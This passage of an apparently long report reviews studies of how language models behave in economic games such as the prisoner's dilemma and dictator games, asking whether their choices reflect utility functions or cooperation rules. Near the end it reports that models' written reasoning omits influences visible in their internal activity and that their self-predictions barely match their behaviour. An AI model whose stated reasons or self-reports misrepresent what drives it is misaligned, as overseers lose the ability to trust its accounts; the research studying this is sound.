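| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% |

GPT-4o's fitted guilt of 0.61 is above the level required to return cooperation in all six dilemmas, so a player who maximized this function perfectly would always do so, just like a player who followed the rule. People's average guilt of 0.24 is enough in only two of the dilemmas, so a change in payoffs can easily move a person from defecting to cooperating. GPT-4o's nearly flat responses therefore don't favor the rule over the utility function.

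GPT-4o's responses also varied somewhat with the payoffs. The second mover in a trust game faces the same condition, with a required guilt weight of 0.17 to 0.50. Across the six dilemmas and six trust games, three games require a guilt weight of at least 0.50. GPT-4o repaid the other player 86%, 88% and 90% of the time in those three, and at least 98% of the time in the other nine. In the ultimatum games, where rejecting an offer gave each player 10 points, it accepted 96% of offers that left it 20 points and the proposer 80, but only 54% of offers that left it 15 and the proposer 85. A noisy utility maximizer should make inconsistent choices in games like these, but so would someone whose rule had an exception for large temptations or insulting offers.

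A larger temptation would be a better test. If T rose from 90 to 150 in the first dilemma, cooperation would require a guilt of 0.75. The fitted function predicts that GPT-4o would then nearly always defect, while the rule "cooperate when possible" predicts no change.

Another of Lu and colleagues' results does count against the fitted function. Their main experiment used adapted instructions. When they gave GPT-4o the exact instructions that people had received, it kept cooperating even after the first mover defected. Envy and guilt can't explain this, because neither ever favors cooperating with a defector. The other player's choice and the payoffs were the same under both sets of instructions, so the wording must have made the difference.

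### Other models, other functions

Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models that reason before answering. Both hardly ever cooperated, except by accepting unequal offers in the ultimatum game, and they expected little cooperation from others. These choices are consistent with self-interest alone, without guilt or envy.

This agrees with the results of *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which mostly studied decisions that involved no other person. The paper tested whether models' choices satisfy four axioms, including transitivity, that together guarantee that a utility function can describe choices between gambles. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, and they maximized expected gains when given no other instructions. Models that answered directly often failed basic tests, and the paper concludes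 that economic experiments on them have no firm basis. If this is right, GPT-4o's short answers may not have come from any consistent preferences.

But o3-mini doesn't look selfish in every experiment. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared how people and four models punished unequal divisions of 30 units, when punishing usually reduced the punisher's own payoff. o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times people's. A player who maximizes her own points never gives up points to punish unless she expects something in return, so self-interest can't explain both sets of results.

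People punished more as the division became more unequal. The models punished far more for a division of 16 to 14 than for an even one, but barely more for 20 to 10 than for 16 to 14, and the cost of punishing affected them less than it did people. This looks like a rule against unequal divisions, but as with GPT-4o, a large enough weight on inequality would produce the same pattern, because even a gap of 2 units would outweigh most costs.

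### Dividing money with a stranger

Cook and colleagues used dictator games to study ten language models that anyone can download, though they used two of them in only some exercises. Most models divided the money almost equally. When they fitted Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, Cook and colleagues found that the models were more averse to inequality than people usually are.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight other models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request to divide $10 and gave each version to every model ten times. Most models typically split the money equally. An earlier review found that people give away about 28% on average.

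An equal split reveals little about Fehr and Schmidt's weights. Any guilt weight above 0.5 produces one, so a model that always splits equally could have a weight of 0.51 or 5. Its envy weight could have any value, since the chooser never has to fall behind. Einwiller and colleagues often saw Grok, Gemini and Llama give away more than half. This doesn't fit the function, because it costs the giver money and leaves the giver behind. A model that does this must either be giving the recipient's money more weight than its own or not be maximizing any function of the two payoffs.

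The models' generosity also depended on wording. When Cook and colleagues disguised the division as a currency exchange, models became more self-interested. They also chose differently when the prompt described the situation in the third person. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiments, Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Several models also became more generous when given the general instructions that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot. DeepSeek's model and Claude stayed close to an equal split across almost all wordings, amounts and units.

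A model that values other people's payoffs may still produce the currency-exchange result, because it has no reason to give money away if the disguise hides the fact that someone else receives it. That explanation doesn't work for "BTC" and "Bitcoin", where an outcome-based function can't fit Gemini's choices unless Gemini took the two words to mean different things.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted Fehr and Schmidt's function to a Gemma model's choices in the ultimatum game and found an envy weight of about 0.45 and a guilt weight of about 0.54. A model with that envy weight would reject offers below about 24% of the money. As with GPT-4o, guilt was stronger than envy, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed about people. The paper calls Gemma's envy low by human standards, but it is nearly three times the human estimate of 0.16 that van Leeuwen and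 Alger found. A model can therefore look more or less envious than people, depending on which human estimate we choose.

### The same models in allocation tasks and games

So far, each function describes a model in one kind of task. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, asked whether one function could describe the same model in several. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B with this function:

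U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × (gap between the payoffs) + e × (benefit to the environment).

The weight *a* measures the model's altruism. At 0 only the model's own payoff counts, at 0.5 both payoffs count equally, and at 1 only the partner's counts. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* give the relative importance of money, equality and the environment. Their absolute values add up to 1, and *q* is negative when the model's choices favor inequality. The function treats being ahead of the partner and being behind alike, so it has no separate terms for envy and guilt.

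Abels and colleagues fitted a second set of parameters for how well a model acts on its preferences. These cover how reliably it picks the best option, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may give no weight to its partner's payoff, or it may have failed to plan ahead. Fitting both sets of parameters together allows for either explanation, although Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't always distinguish between them.

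In all three games, the model and a partner each received 10 tokens per round for one to five rounds and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- **Public-goods game.** Each token contributed pays back part of its value to the contributor and also pays the partner. If it returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, contributing costs the model 0.4. With no concern for equality or the environment, it should contribute in a single round only if *a* is above 1/3.
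- **Collective-risk game.** If the two contribute too little in total, they may lose some or all of the tokens they kept.
- **Common-pool game.** Both draw on a shared stock. Taking too much reduces the return on each unit and can make the stock collapse.

The choices also had environmental effects, which the prompt reported separately from the tokens. In some public-goods games, contributing harmed the environment, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment would lead to opposite choices. Abels and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for each game and repeated 100 of them ten times to see how much the models' choices varied.

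The partner was a script that always chose the same number, copied the model's last move, or punished a low contribution for one round. The prompt specified which script the model faced, so the model didn't need to guess what its partner would do.

Separately, the models completed fifteen preference tests with no strategic element. These included Murphy and colleagues' slider measure, other tasks that involved dividing money, and choices between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental cause.

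When the prompt included no instructions about what to value, all three models counted their own and the recipient's payoffs about equally in the tests, so *a* was near 0.5, but *a* was close to zero in every game. The environment also mattered less in the games than in the tests, and the weight on equality was near zero in both.

Abels and colleagues checked whether this difference affected behavior by using the weights from the tests to predict the last round of each game. No rounds follow it, so poor planning can't explain a mistake. In every game, the models still earned more for themselves than the weights predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public-goods game, where they kept a lot and left their partners little.

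A selfish choice can also help the other player. Suppose the two players in the collective-risk game are 5 tokens short of the target, and missing it brings a 90% chance of losing everything. A selfish player with 10 tokens keeps 5 for certain if she contributes 5, but only 1 on average if she contributes nothing, so she contributes, which protects her partner too. The partners therefore did fairly well in the collective-risk and common-pool games even though the models gave almost no weight to the partners' payoffs.

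The scripts may explain part of the gap between the tests and the games. A model that gives weight to people's payoffs has little reason to give weight to the payoffs of a partner that the prompt describes as a fixed rule. GPT-4o's prompts, by contrast, described its partner as another participant. Abels and colleagues note that they didn't test unknown or adaptive partners and that they described each game in only one way. A version with the same payoffs and a human partner would show how much the script mattered.

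### Where the estimates agree

We can compare these results by rewriting each function so that the weights on one's own payoff and the other's add up to 1. The table shows the weight on the other's payoff and leaves out the small Kantian terms. A negative weight means the other's gains count as losses.

| Source | Who chose | Task | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Leeuwen and Alger | People | 18 games | 0.24 | −0.16 |
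| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same 18 games | 0.61 | −0.04 |
| *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* | A Gemma model | Ultimatum game | 0.54 | −0.45 |
| Abels and colleagues | Three models | Tests without strategy | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Abels and colleagues | The same three models | Games with scripted partners | About 0 | About 0 |

In the first three rows for models, a model that is ahead values the other's payoff at least about as much as its own, which is consistent with the equal splits in dictator games. The models differ when they are behind, with weights ranging from −0.45 to 0.5. Some would give up some of their own payoff to reduce another's lead and some would do so to increase it, so "inequality-averse" is a poor description of language models in general. The last row does not show the generosity found in the first three.

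The near-zero weight on equality in Abels and colleagues' tests is consistent with the equal splits found elsewhere. If a model's utility function weights both payoffs equally, every division of a fixed sum has the same utility, so even a tiny weight on equality would make the model split equally.

### Does a function fitted in one game predict another?

Abels and colleagues also tested whether the function could detect differences they had created themselves, by giving the models 24 personas. One described someone who cares about other people's material outcomes but not their own. The fitted weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between intended and fitted values of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests. In the games, fitted altruism averaged 0.05 for personas with an intended value of 0 and 0.93 for those with an intended value of 1. The models could therefore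 act on a partner's payoff when told to, so their near-zero altruism without a persona wasn't due to a lack of ability.

The fit was worse for instructions that balanced several goals. Personas meant to give money a weight of one-third had a fitted weight of 0.47, and those meant to give it one-half had a fitted weight of 0.48. The fit also depended on the game. A persona that cared only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. Its fitted weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public-goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

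Abels and colleagues then fitted all the parameters in one game and used them, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player who had exactly the preferences in the persona's instructions and almost never made mistakes. Three models and six ways to go from one game to another gave 18 comparisons, and the transferred function predicted the model's actual choice more often in 15 of them. The exceptions were Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, predicted from either of the other games, and Muse's choices in the public-goods game, predicted from the common-pool game.

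In every comparison, the transferred function also gave the models' actual choices a higher probability than the ideal player did. This is weaker evidence, because the ideal player's predictions put nearly all the probability on one choice and so score very badly whenever a model chooses another. Results for the overall payoffs were mixed. Predictions from the collective-risk game were always closer to the actual pattern than the ideal player's, while predictions from the common-pool game to the public-goods game were always further away. The collective-risk game was the best source for all three models, perhaps because contributing there requires the player to give something up, as in the public-goods game, and can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool game.

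This is better evidence for a stable utility function than a good fit in one game. But the comparison used models with personas, and each persona's instructions were the same in every game. The results may show that an instruction such as "care about other people" has similar effects in different games, rather than that the model has stable preferences of its own. Without personas, altruism was near zero in all three games, which is also consistent, but all three games used scripted partners.

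### Do preferred outcomes motivate a model?

A utility function can predict what someone chooses, and for people it usually also indicates what they will work for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether it also indicates what language models will work for, using seven models including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes saved a certain number of people of a given religion or nationality, some saved animals of a given species, and others were government policies. They used these choices to estimate each model's utility for every outcome. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. By this measure, each model ranked the outcomes clearly and consistently.

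The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the prompts had offered.

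| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to do well against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference, given that chance was 50% and the margin of error was about 2.5 percentage points, but a direct instruction made a large difference. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online account of the experiment, explains that the researchers chose writing tasks because the same instruction didn't raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. Models apparently already do their best on those tests, which would have hidden any effect of the outcomes.

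Zhou and Ackerman checked other explanations. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, so the outcomes being too similar in value doesn't seem to explain the result. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than offering nothing. The instruction improved the models' work, so they weren't already writing as well as they could. Letting them reason first didn't help on the essays, the only task where the researchers tried it.

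Harmful outcomes, however, did make the work worse, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, so what the work would lead to had some effect on how well the models did it. A utility function that gives harmful outcomes a large negative value could explain this, but so could a rule against helping harmful causes. The rule seems slightly more plausible, because the researchers deliberately picked causes that developers had probably trained the models not to support, and no good outcome improved the work.

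Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings don't act as desires, and that troubling preferences revealed by such rankings are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits their evidence on writing quality, but the second needs qualification. A model that writes equally well for any cause may still favor one group over another when asked to choose between them, as happened in the first part of the experiment. Someone who uses a model to divide money or allocate medical treatment would care about those choices, whether or not the model would work harder for the outcome it prefers.

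## Do language models respond to payoffs or apply a rule of cooperation?

Researchers have run several of the tests described above on language models, mainly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a model sees what its partner did in earlier rounds. They must first identify which rule, if any, fits the model's moves.

### Inferring a rule from a record of moves

Researchers often consider two rules besides always cooperating, always defecting and tit for tat. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. The table shows what Rose would play under each rule if Colin cooperated (C) twice, defected (D) twice and then cooperated again.

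| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin's moves | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Rose: always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Rose: tit for tat | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Rose: win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Rose: grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Rose: always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D |

If Rose cooperates in the first three rounds, her record fits four of the five rules. Her move in round 4 shows whether she always cooperates, and her move in round 5 shows whether she follows win-stay, lose-shift. We need round 6 to distinguish tit for tat from grim trigger. If Colin had never defected, all four rules would have produced the same record however long the game lasted. A self-interested Rose who expected Colin to copy her might also have cooperated.

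In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared models' ten-round games with four of these rules, leaving out grim trigger. When no rule fitted a game exactly, they used a neural network trained on simulated players to pick the closest one. Of the games labelled tit for tat, 94.6% matched none of the four rules exactly. A report that a model "plays tit for tat" may mean only that its play was closer to that rule than to the other three.

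Economists often use strategy frequency estimation instead. They assume that each player follows one rule from a list, apart from occasional slips, and estimate the share of players following each rule by finding the shares that make the recorded moves most likely. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used this method on games in which 234 people played either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. Tit for tat described GPT-5.2 best throughout. When players could chat before every round, the most common strategy among people was unconditional cooperation against the AI and tit for tat against another person. But Anwar and Georgalos warn that the method couldn't cleanly separate these two strategies, because cooperation was so common that few games included a response to a defection.

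Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the problem by asking each model directly what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times. They used the payoffs in Rose's matrix, called the choices L and R, and varied the chance that the game would stop after each round. In another set of games, each player got 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, and defecting gave a player x more than cooperating, whatever the other did.

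| Model | Closest rule in the basic game | As the chance of stopping rose | As x rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver: defects only after cooperating with a defector | No change | No change until x reached 10, when cooperation no longer benefited the pair |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Win-stay, lose-shift, with some variation | Cooperated less at the start and after mutual cooperation | Switched to a version of grim trigger that often defects first |
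| GPT-4o | Grim trigger | No steady trend | Switched from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperated less after its own defections | Cooperated less, and almost never when x was very large |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Tit for tat, but sometimes forgiving | Grim trigger throughout | Cooperated less after mutual defection, though unevenly |

Most of the models took some account of how much payoff they gave up by cooperating, GPT-5 most clearly. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much more as if it followed one fixed rule. A high weight on the partner's payoff could explain why it kept cooperating as x rose, but not why it always defected after a partner had exploited it, unless it expected the partner to defect again or was trying to influence the partner's later moves.

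### Multiplying every payoff

Han and colleagues tested whether models respond to the incentives or to the numbers themselves by giving five models a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, framed as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimize. The basic penalties were 0 for defecting alone, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating alone. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Each model played a copy of itself in five languages, and the prompt described each copy as cooperative or selfish.

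This table shows how often the models cooperated, in percent, at seven of the ten scales. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest rates across all ten.

| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.25 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
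| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

Larger penalties made GPT and Grok more cooperative overall and made Gemini and Qwen somewhat less so. Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt, but this may be due to wording, since the Chinese and Arabic prompts described penalties but asked the model to maximize a reward. In English alone, Grok's cooperation varied by 85.5 percentage points. The changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because all five were statistically significant, and when Han and colleagues repeated four of Gemini's conditions, the results differed by at most 3.8 points. People usually respond only modestly to higher stakes.

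The following check, which is this report's and not Han and colleagues', tests whether a noisy maximizer could produce these results. In the noise model described earlier, a maximizer with a linear utility function becomes more consistent as the payoffs grow. Suppose Rose cooperates 60% of the time at the basic scale and her expectations of Colin stay the same. She should cooperate 69% of the time if the payoffs double, 98% if they are ten times as large, and almost exactly 50% if they are a hundredth of the size. Larger payoffs move her further from 50% but can't move her across it. Grok and GPT both crossed 50%, which this model can't explain if their expectations of the other player stayed the same.

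These averages could mislead because they combine copies with different instructions, whose cooperation rates could move in opposite directions. The effect of the instructions is therefore a better test. At the two smallest scales, Qwen cooperated 91 percentage points more often when the prompt described it as selfish than when it described it as cooperative. One rate must have been at least 91% and the other at most 9%, so Qwen was very consistent at scales where a noisy linear maximizer should choose almost at random. At larger scales, where such a maximizer should become more consistent, the difference shrank to 68 points.

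A term in the utility function that doesn't grow with the payoffs, such as the kindness term in Rabin's model, would let cooperation cross 50%, but cooperation should then move steadily in one direction as the payoffs grow. Grok's cooperation fell between ×0.25 and ×0.5, rose again, fell at ×100 and rose again at ×1,000. Changed expectations might explain some of this, since each copy was responding to another copy, but a change of units gives a model no good reason to expect its partner to act differently.

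The results therefore count against any simple, stable function of the payoffs, and equally against a rule that ignores payoffs, which would have produced flat lines. Claude's average is nearly flat, but the effect of the prompt's description of Claude reversed with scale. At the two smallest scales, Claude cooperated 22 points less when the prompt called it cooperative than when it called it selfish, and at larger scales 21 points more. A utility function or a rule could fit these results only if it also depended on how the numbers are written or how the model interprets the story around them. Han and colleagues found that an extra decimal place changed Gemini's cooperation by only about one point, so number formatting alone probably isn't the explanation.

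### The chance of another round

A self-interested player has a reason to cooperate if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose Colin plays grim trigger and the chance of another round is always δ. If Rose cooperates throughout, she expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). If she defects throughout, she gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. In general, with T, R and P for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs, the condition is

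δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Anwar and Georgalos review two earlier experiments in which models responded little or not at all to the chance of another round. Kasberger and colleagues had two GPT-3.5 agents play each other. The agents' cooperation hardly changed with that chance or with the reward for cooperating, although both affect how often people and reinforcement-learning programs cooperate. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't respond to the chance of another round either. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for newer models that play the same partner repeatedly.

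Such results look like evidence for a rule, but the probabilities in some of the recent experiments were too high to show this.

| Experiment | T, R, P | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays against grim trigger | δ used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | 5, 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 0.99 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Anwar and Georgalos | 37, 30, 17 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

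At every probability in the table, a selfish player who expects grim trigger has no reason to stop cooperating. Llama's unchanging use of grim trigger in Pal and colleagues' experiment is therefore compatible with self-interest, as is GPT-5.2's tit for tat against people. But unlike the models, people respond to changes above the threshold, perhaps because they are unsure what their partner will do.

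Claude Sonnet 4's Forgiver strategy is harder to defend as self-interest. Forgiver punishes for only one round at a time, so a partner who always defects earns 5, then 1, then 5 again. In an endless game, this averages 3 per round, the same as mutual cooperation. If the game may stop, defecting earns more because the 5 comes first. With a 50% chance of stopping after each round, always defecting earns the partner about 7.3 points and cooperating earns 6, but Claude didn't change its strategy.

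Models cooperate more in repeated games than in single rounds, which is better evidence that they respond to incentives. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on four social dilemmas and told each model to maximize its own points. In single-round games, all except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 in single-round games and 0.59 when the same partners played repeatedly. A model that cooperated whenever it could would have cooperated in both.

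But the models did worse when they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's history. The average payoff was then 0.23 or 0.32, depending on how much history they saw. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what self-interest predicts. They seem to handle the familiar repeated game better than a less familiar version in which similar reasoning applies.

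### Differences between developers and generations

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four of Anthropic's larger models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, and newer models have since replaced them.

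Comparisons between small and large models are less certain. The small models played both each other and fixed programs, while most of the large ones played only the programs, and only once in each condition. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate less if most of its partners defect, so part of the 30-point gap between Claude Haiku and the larger Claude models may come from the difference in partners.

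The models also cooperated in different ways. In ten-round games, the prompt gave the number of rounds, so a self-interested player should defect in the last one.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |

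Gemini 3 Pro's record fits a self-interested player who cooperates only while it can gain from the partner's later moves. It doesn't fit tit for tat, which would still cooperate in the last round with a partner who had just cooperated. It also doesn't fit a guilt weight above 0.4, which would make Gemini cooperate in the last round if it expected the partner to cooperate.

Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but notes that the model may not reason backward from the end of the game. Tit for tat would explain its cooperation in the last round equally well. If about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9, the model's response rates in the table would give 57% cooperation in round 10. Inequity aversion could produce the same pattern. These results count against a large fixed weight on the partner's payoff, because a model with that weight would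 often cooperate with defectors.

Pal and colleagues had also found differences between the models in games they knew would last exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama cooperated in every round. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and it did so in every game. Gemini's behavior at the end of a game seems to have changed within one generation, so an estimate of one model's motives may not apply to its successor.

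### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models that reasoned at length before answering cooperated less than others. The results for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which rarely cooperated in the games described earlier, are consistent with this. But in the newer experiments, turning reasoning on or off in the same model made little difference to cooperation. Affonso found that two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of which reasons first, cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning.

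Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now use text written by reasoning models to train even the models that answer directly. If so, a model that answers directly may have learned from that text to defect, without doing any reasoning itself.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines how one model with 14 billion parameters reasons before each move in 30-round dilemmas against five programs. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after each sentence and measured which program it thought it was facing and what it would do. Its belief about the opponent usually settled before its decision did. Against a program that always defected, the belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning, while the decision typically settled at 98%. Removing a single sentence could change how the model continued, which suggests that the reasoning did more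 than justify a decision it had already made.

This model behaved rather like the individualists in Kuhlman and Marshello's experiment. It defected once it recognized a partner who always cooperated, and tended to cooperate when it recognized tit for tat. But it often misidentified its partner. After several rounds of mutual defection, it increasingly took a tit-for-tat partner for one that always defects, so it kept defecting. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where its final identification was wrong, it had considered the right one earlier and abandoned it. An observer who saw only its moves might have concluded that it was competitive.

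### Can we believe a model's stated reasons?

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to search the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. The most common were maximizing one's own points and looking for an equilibrium. In public-goods games, the models cited self-interest in about 90% of decisions. They hardly ever mentioned inequality or social norms. In the single-round games, only a few of Gemini's answers mentioned trust or the group's welfare.

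This seems to favor self-interest over both a changed utility and a rule of cooperation, but the prompt had told the models to maximize their own points, so their reasoning may do little more than repeat the instruction. In Affonso's experiment, Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models, even in the last round. Either an agent that values equal payoffs or one that follows a norm of returning cooperation could write those words.

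Written reasoning can also leave things out. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* also examined which words the model's internal activity made likely before they appeared in the text. In one round, it found signs of the idea of exploitation 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model first wrote "exploit". So although the text affected the choice, it was an incomplete record of what influenced that choice.

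Asking models to predict their own behavior is even less useful. Across nine behavioral tests in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave worked just as well, at 0.28. If a model says that it always returns cooperation, it may be describing how it thinks AI assistants behave.

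### Changing the wording and the partner

Pal and colleagues added single sentences to their prompt while keeping every payoff the same. "Be a saint" made four of the five models always cooperate, and "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five defect almost every time. These sentences give the model a goal, so a maximizer should respond to them too.

When told to "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Two players who always defect get 1 point each per round, while two who cooperate get 3 each, so the instruction would have made these models earn less against their own copies. They seem to have associated the wording with defection without calculating which strategy earns the most in a repeated game. Given the same instruction, GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated after mutual cooperation.

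Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, also found that telling seven models to be rational made some more cooperative and others less. Using each model's choices in five to ten scenarios, they could still account for about half of the variation in its other choices, on average.

Models may cooperate with their own copies through team reasoning, in which they think of the copies as part of a "we", or because they expect the copies to choose as they do. In the same study, Cuhel and colleagues found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices would match theirs as with a copy. This supports the second explanation, although a model could also come to see such a stranger as a teammate.

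Coordination games have been less informative. Affonso reports coordination scores between 0.62 and 0.85, but these combine six games, none of which is Hi-Lo and one of which gives the players opposite interests. In Tewolde and colleagues' stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag. A team reasoner should choose it, at least if it expects its partner to reason the same way. A cautious self-interested player might not, because hunting the stag alone gives a low payoff.

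### Misunderstanding and textbook answers

Some of these choices may reflect neither a utility function nor a rule of cooperation. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when the prompt described it as cooperative and 80% when the prompt described it as selfish. They think the interrogation story is the most likely reason, because a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police. If Qwen took "cooperative" to mean helping the police, it was following the instruction when it informed on its partner, which the experiment counted as defection. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, GPT-4o made a different kind of mistake by sometimes choosing at random to "stay unpredictable", even when it recognized that one choice was always better.

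Models also do worse as games become more complicated. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between a game's complexity and how often a model chose the standard game-theoretic action was about −0.4 for most models, similar to the −0.44 for people. It was only −0.18 for GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before it chooses. An unexpected choice in a complicated game is therefore weak evidence about what a model values.

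The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did best on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a simple game, but Tewolde and colleagues suspect that its frequent appearance in training text is part of the reason. Neutral labels such as L and R make the game harder to recognize, but a model may still recognize it by the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 if these appeared in its training text. It could then defect in a single-round game and cooperate in a repeated one by following textbook advice, without comparing any payoffs.

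Varying both the payoffs and the chance of another round would help to separate these explanations. Suppose the chance is 0.6 and the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 9. The minimum chance at which cooperation is a best response to grim trigger rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so a self-interested player should stop cooperating. A model that has only learned to cooperate in repeated games should keep cooperating. If a model stops, multiplying all the original payoffs by ten, which leaves the minimum at 0.5, would show whether it was responding to the incentives or just to a larger number.

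## What happens when a cooperative disposition is prompted or trained in?

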